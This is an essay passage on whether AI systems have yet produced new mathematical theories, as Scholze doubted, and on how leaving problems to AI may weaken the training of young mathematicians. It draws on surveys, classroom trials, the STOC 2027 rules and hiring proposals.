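Tao gave an example from astronomy in *Terence Tao*, a conversation with Patel. Johannes Kepler found three laws of planetary motion but could not explain them. Isaac Newton's theory, which explains all three, came about a century later. Patel adds that Copernicus's model, with the sun at the centre and circular orbits, was at first less accurate than Ptolemy's, which had the earth at the centre. Anyone who judged the two by their predictions would have kept the worse theory. Patel's conversation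 with Sanderson has a chapter on the same problem. According to the chapter's title, verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century.

Recognition can come more quickly in mathematics. Specialists saw the value of perfectoid spaces within months, and AI tools may help people try out a new definition faster. But the lack of a recognised theory on 23 October is weak evidence that AI cannot build one. Even if the 6 October release had contained a great new theory, seventeen days later mathematicians would have had hundreds of badly written papers, some with strange definitions whose purpose nobody yet understood, much as they actually did.

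Given this uncertainty, a strange construction is not enough to prove Scholze wrong. But he could have known at most that nobody had found a theory in those papers, not that they contained none.

### What would count as a counterexample

To refute Scholze, an AI would have to introduce a definition or general method itself, rather than apply one that a person supplied, and mathematicians outside the company would have to use it for other problems, ideally including new ones. A proof that is long, famous or unlike anything a person would write would not be enough on its own. The theory could be hard to read at first, since people can rewrite it, as they have done with the proof about Landau–Siegel zeros.

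A theory that a person and an AI developed together would be a borderline case. Scholze gets the credit for perfectoid spaces despite his adviser's suggestion. By the same standard, Claude could still be credited even with Alpöge's steering, if the central concepts were Claude's.

Only work that existed by 23 October could show that Scholze was wrong when he spoke. The chains of theta lifts, the compression in the VP versus VNP proofs and the November tensor paper came later, but the code in the Unique Games proof already existed. If complexity theorists build a body of work on that code over the next few years, his statement was false when he made it, although no one could have known that then. An early sign would be a paper by people with no connection to OpenAI that uses the code to solve a different problem.

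## Whether leaving problems to AI weakens mathematical training

Finding other uses for the code in the Unique Games proof will require people who can think about one hard question for months or years. Scholze fears that AI endangers the training that produces such people. Nobody seems to have tested this on research mathematicians, but researchers have run experiments with school pupils and undergraduates, and young mathematicians have begun to describe how AI affects their own work.

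### How open problems train people

A mathematics student starts with exercises that have known answers and take an hour or an evening. Later, a doctoral adviser suggests an open problem that looks manageable, often a small extension of a known result, and the student then moves on to harder ones. At each stage the student has to spend longer on a question without knowing whether the current approach will work. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, writes that for centuries learning mathematics has meant "learning to struggle productively".

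A student can learn more from a failed attempt at a proof than from the answer. For n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the formula n² + n + 41 gives 41, 43, 47 and 53, which are all prime, so a student might try to prove that it always gives a prime. The natural approach is to rule out the possible prime factors one by one. The number 2 never divides the result, because n² + n is always even and 41 is odd. Similar checks rule out 3, 5, 7 and every other prime up to 37. The attempt fails at 41, because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

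The statement is false, but the student now knows why it looked true. A composite number with no prime factor below 41 must be at least 41 × 41. The formula gives values smaller than that for every n up to 39, so its first forty values must be prime. A chatbot would supply the counterexample n = 40 in seconds, and the student might then stop looking, as the young Gowers might have if he had been given a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

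Mathematicians also need problems for their careers. A solved problem becomes a thesis or a paper, and papers help them get a post where they can try something harder. In August, Understanding AI pointed out that teaching students may become more difficult as AI learns to solve the manageable problems that advisers have traditionally given them.

In an interview with the magazine Der Spiegel, which the taz quotes, Scholze compared mathematics to a landscape in which the Millennium problems are distant peaks. He said that AI charges at the summit and may not notice a much easier path up the back of the mountain. He does not want to fly to the top by helicopter and study the landscape from above afterwards. He also asked what kind of society results if people are always tempted to consult AI first because it knows better anyway.

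Terence Tao is much more willing to use AI, but according to the commentator Alberto (2026), he too thinks that struggling with a problem changes the mathematician. Alberto adds that much of a proof's value disappears along with the struggle. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao himself wrote that the solution came "at the cost of lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed, and new targets located", according to The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026).

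Better writing might not restore the training lost by leaving problems to AI. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao warns that AI can polish a proof too much. Removing typos and awkward phrasing helps the reader, but AI may also remove the "natural" friction, presumably the effort that the ideas demand, and leave a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from".

Machines have taken over mathematical problems before, which is one reason to doubt that leaving problems to AI weakens training. Understanding AI quotes a 2014 book by Jordan Ellenberg, who observed that many calculations that once counted as research no longer do. He expected mathematicians to call whatever machines took over next "computation" and move on. On this view, students will struggle with harder problems instead. But a beginner can't start with the harder problems, and today's models can solve many of those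 too.

### Doctoral students and postdocs in the autumn of 2026

The most detailed evidence about young mathematicians comes from *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a survey by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three young mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. They asked whether respondents' probability of continuing in academic mathematics had changed over the last couple of months, and 69.9% said it had decreased.

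The questionnaire spread through colleagues, email lists and chat groups, so worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. Its authors warn against treating it as rigorous data. It was open from 17 September to 8 October, and almost all the answers arrived before OpenAI's October release. They therefore show the mood shortly before Scholze's interview but not the effect of the release.

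Some of the written answers describe what Scholze is worried about. One respondent sometimes lets AI explain an argument step by step instead of working it out, and feels that this is "making me stupider" because each time makes it harder to read the next paper unaided. Another gets stuck less often because AI offers endless suggestions, but has missed obvious observations that were not among them. This respondent finds it hard to keep looking for a sixth idea when AI has offered five.

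Other respondents have benefited from AI. One no longer has to wait for the next meeting with an adviser to clear up questions about a paper. Another spends less time on the details of arguments and more on formulating problems and seeing how the pieces fit together. That sounds close to the work Scholze values most, so AI may give some students more time for deeper thought. But another respondent finds it harder to justify small steps towards a theory once somebody has solved, by other means, the problem that was meant to test it.

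Students who want to struggle with problems themselves cannot always do so. One respondent's adviser expects heavy use of AI, which leaves less time to learn things slowly. A doctoral student who avoids AI for fear of losing the ability to solve problems sees people who use it publish more. Another respondent's laboratory had agreed to work on a problem without using AI to generate ideas. A visiting graduate student heard about the problem and privately sent the head of the laboratory an AI-generated proof. The two doctoral students whom Maximilian Stegemeyer mentioned to the taz had much the same experience with their thesis problems.

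Fear of such incidents changes how people choose their work. One respondent had already been put off at least two projects by the thought of spending two months on a known conjecture only for AI to solve it at once. Some now hesitate to share unfinished work. One says that authors can no longer list open problems or future directions in a paper, although such lists help students find something to work on.

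AI can therefore discourage long thought by tempting people to stop early and by making long projects risky even for those who keep going.

Only individual accounts are available for the weeks after the October release. Stegemeyer told the taz that the release was a huge disruption, especially for young mathematicians on fixed-term contracts, many of whom now worry about what comes next. The article's author received a message from a former fellow student, who had already finished his dissertation, saying that everything was worthless now. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) raises a further danger, that talented students will conclude there is no meaningful future in graduate mathematics and never start. Surveys of people who began graduate study would not include these students.

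### What happened when pupils practised with AI

The experiment closest to Scholze's worry took place at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which involved nearly a thousand pupils over four 90-minute sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they took an exam without help.

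For the practice part, the researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. Some pupils had only their books and notes. Others could also use OpenAI's GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window. The rest had a tutoring version of GPT-4, instructed to give hints instead of answers. It also had correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes.

During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. In the exam, which everyone took without AI, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Pupils who had used the tutoring version did about as well as those who had never had it.

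Many pupils with the ordinary chatbot simply asked it for the answer, and they did not realize they had learned less than the others. This is a reason not to rely on young mathematicians' own reports of whether AI helps or hurts their learning. GPT-4 also got only about half of the practice problems right. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, which would remove one source of harm but make copying the answer more tempting.

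### Three trials from 2026

More recent trials have had mixed results. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind (2026) tested its own Gemini tutor in teacher-led lessons. Eight weeks of use raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress in Sierra Leone. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The stronger students gained the most.

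*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning platform. Khan Academy produced small gains both with and without an AI tutor, and students who had the tutor seldom used it.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 30 instructors at a US university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with sections of the same course without it, which would move a median student to about the 36th percentile.

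### Why the results differ

The design of the tool is one reason. The Turkish experiment is the best evidence on this point because it was the only one that compared two versions of the same model in the same school. Pupils whose chatbot gave answers could finish the practice problems without doing the thinking that the exam required, while those who got hints still had to do some of it.

How people use a tool also matters. In Sierra Leone, teachers led the sessions, so pupils were less free to use the tutor as a shortcut. In Tennessee, students mostly ignored the tutor, so the result there is weak evidence of what regular use would do.

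The effect may also depend on what AI replaces. A pupil who otherwise has little help can gain a lot from a mediocre AI tutor, while a university student who uses one may stop asking people who would have explained the subject better. A university committee at MIT found that AI had reduced participation in online discussions and attendance at office hours, when students can bring questions to their instructors. The committee also heard anecdotes of fewer groups studying together, according to Higher Ed Dive's *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*. A difference in what AI replaced could explain why a tutor helped in Sierra Leone and hurt at the US university, but the two trials differed in so many respects that this is a guess.

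### From a school exam to years of research

All of these experiments measure how well people learn known methods. Scholze was talking about the ability to think about a hard question for a long time, and in research that question may have no known answer. A pupil who copies solutions during practice does worse in an exam an hour later, but the exam does not show whether the pupil would also give up sooner on a problem that takes a month.

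Doctoral students should be better protected than pupils because they chose mathematics and can often tell a good argument from a bad one. Several of the survey's respondents also clearly see the danger and try to avoid it. But doctoral students mostly use general-purpose models, which are closer to the ordinary chatbot used in Turkey than to the tutor that gave hints. They therefore have to limit their own use, as Vasiliy Neckrasov does by planning each project himself first.

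The Turkish result makes Scholze's worry more plausible, because it shows that people can do better while practising with AI and yet, without noticing, end up less able to work alone. So far, the only evidence that this leads to a lasting loss of patience in people who do research for years is testimony.

In principle, universities could test this directly by randomly assigning half of their new doctoral students to work without AI for two years. They could then give all the students the same unsolved questions, without AI, and record how long each student persists and what they find. But few students would agree to give up AI while others could use it to publish more, and the models would be very different by the end of the study.

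### Changes to courses and theses

Universities have already begun to respond without such evidence. In September, 24 mathematicians met at Harvard to write recommendations on doctoral programmes as a starting point for discussion in each department, according to Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026).

Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, thinks the goals of graduate training have mostly stayed the same but departments need to state them more clearly. He suggests that doctoral students could be required to defend their definitions, examples and proof structure, as well as any work they did with AI. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* keeps independent problem-solving but gives more weight to collaboration, including the skill of combining human and machine findings.

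The MIT committee found that AI can produce credible solutions to almost any written undergraduate assignment. It recommends that students write by hand in class during the early stages of a project, and that instructors give feedback at every stage, not only on the final version, Higher Ed Dive reports. This makes students think for themselves for at least a few hours, but no department can supervise a doctoral student this way for four years.

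### The rules for STOC 2027

The most specific rules so far come from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its programme committee was worried about authors who use AI to solve important problems without understanding them and then cannot answer basic questions about their own papers. For the 2027 conference, each author may appear on at most five submissions. The organisers publish every submission with its authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but the committee expects them to disclose how.

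STOC's instructions also require a video of 20 to 30 minutes for each paper, in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the work. AI may help with the slides, but a person has to give the talk.

The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665. The cap on papers per author does not limit the number of authors, so it was unlikely to stop such growth by itself, though the total might have been higher without it.

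The computer scientist Lance Fortnow raised several objections in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The cap could hurt students whose adviser is on many papers, because an adviser who has reached the limit cannot submit another with them. The video could disadvantage non-native English speakers and strengthen reviewers' unconscious biases. Fortnow hoped that reviewers would concentrate on the paper, but the video instructions allow them to reject a submission solely for a poor talk. According to STOC's call for papers, authors who need an exception can ask the committee's chair.

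Fortnow also noticed a side effect of making submissions public. Authors used to be able to submit a preliminary result and extend it before publication. If everyone can read the preliminary version, authors may hold it back or use AI to finish the extension quickly, so a rule against careless use of AI could lead a student to use more of it.

The video's larger limitation, given Scholze's concern, is that it tests understanding and not the ability to think for a long time. A student could spend a week learning to explain a proof that AI found in three hours. That week would be well spent, but it is not the same as spending a year trying to find the proof. If a co-author gives the talk, the student does not even have to learn to explain it.

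### Hiring on a few papers

Hiring rules could do more, because they affect how long a young mathematician can spend on one problem. In *How Will We Judge?*, published a few weeks after Scholze's interview, Fortnow (2026) quotes a proposal by a group of professors in theoretical computer science. They want hiring committees to consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three later ones, chosen by the candidate. Committees should also test more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands those three, for example in a talk at the blackboard.

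Under this rule a fourth paper adds nothing, so the doctoral student who avoids AI would have less reason to fear colleagues with ten. But a colleague with ten papers can still choose the best three, which is an advantage over someone who wrote only three. People who published a lot before July 2026 also keep the full benefit of their record, which a student who is just starting cannot match.

Fortnow calls the guidelines a reasonable choice but doubts much of the other evidence that committees rely on. He expects candidates to word their statements about AI use carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once committees use them to judge people. AI already seems to write many recommendation letters. As a department head, he asked applicants for a single paper, and he isn't sure every paper was read. A committee that lacks the time to read one paper will hardly have time to examine a candidate on three.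 Talks at the blackboard also favour confident speakers, as the STOC videos do.

### Problems reserved for learners

One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues proposes giving good small projects to doctoral students even if ChatGPT could do them. This person's first paper began when an older student needed some simple but tedious calculations. AI could probably have done them easily, but the respondent learned a lot and gained a mentor for the rest of the doctorate.

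This makes sense as training. Students learn from textbook exercises even though the author knows the answers, and the failed proof about n² + n + 41 is just as instructive now that anyone can look up the counterexample. Students need to work without seeing the answer, and they can do that even if a machine could find it.

Protecting an open problem is harder, as the visit to the laboratory shows. An AI company testing a model on thousands of problems may solve a student's problem without knowing that the student exists. Secrecy reduces the risk but cuts the student off from people who could help. Another respondent suggests mathematicians ask around more often before starting on a problem, to avoid competition. Asking around works among colleagues who respect each other's claims, but it also tells more people what the problem is.

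Reserving a problem can also harm others. Alberto claims that experts would rather develop one proof themselves than learn ten afterwards, and he raises the objection that this would deprive the world of the other nine. He answers that somebody has to find new paths. A few months' delay does little harm when only one research group needs the result of a tedious calculation. It could do much more when many people are waiting, so small problems are better ones to reserve than famous ones.

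The remaining difficulty is how students would get credit for solving problems that AI can also solve. A doctoral thesis normally has to contain something new, and a journal may not publish a result that AI can produce in an afternoon. Universities could accept a result that a student found independently, even if a machine had found it first, and question the student about the approaches that failed as well as the one that worked. Someone who had only read the finished proof would find those questions hard to answer.
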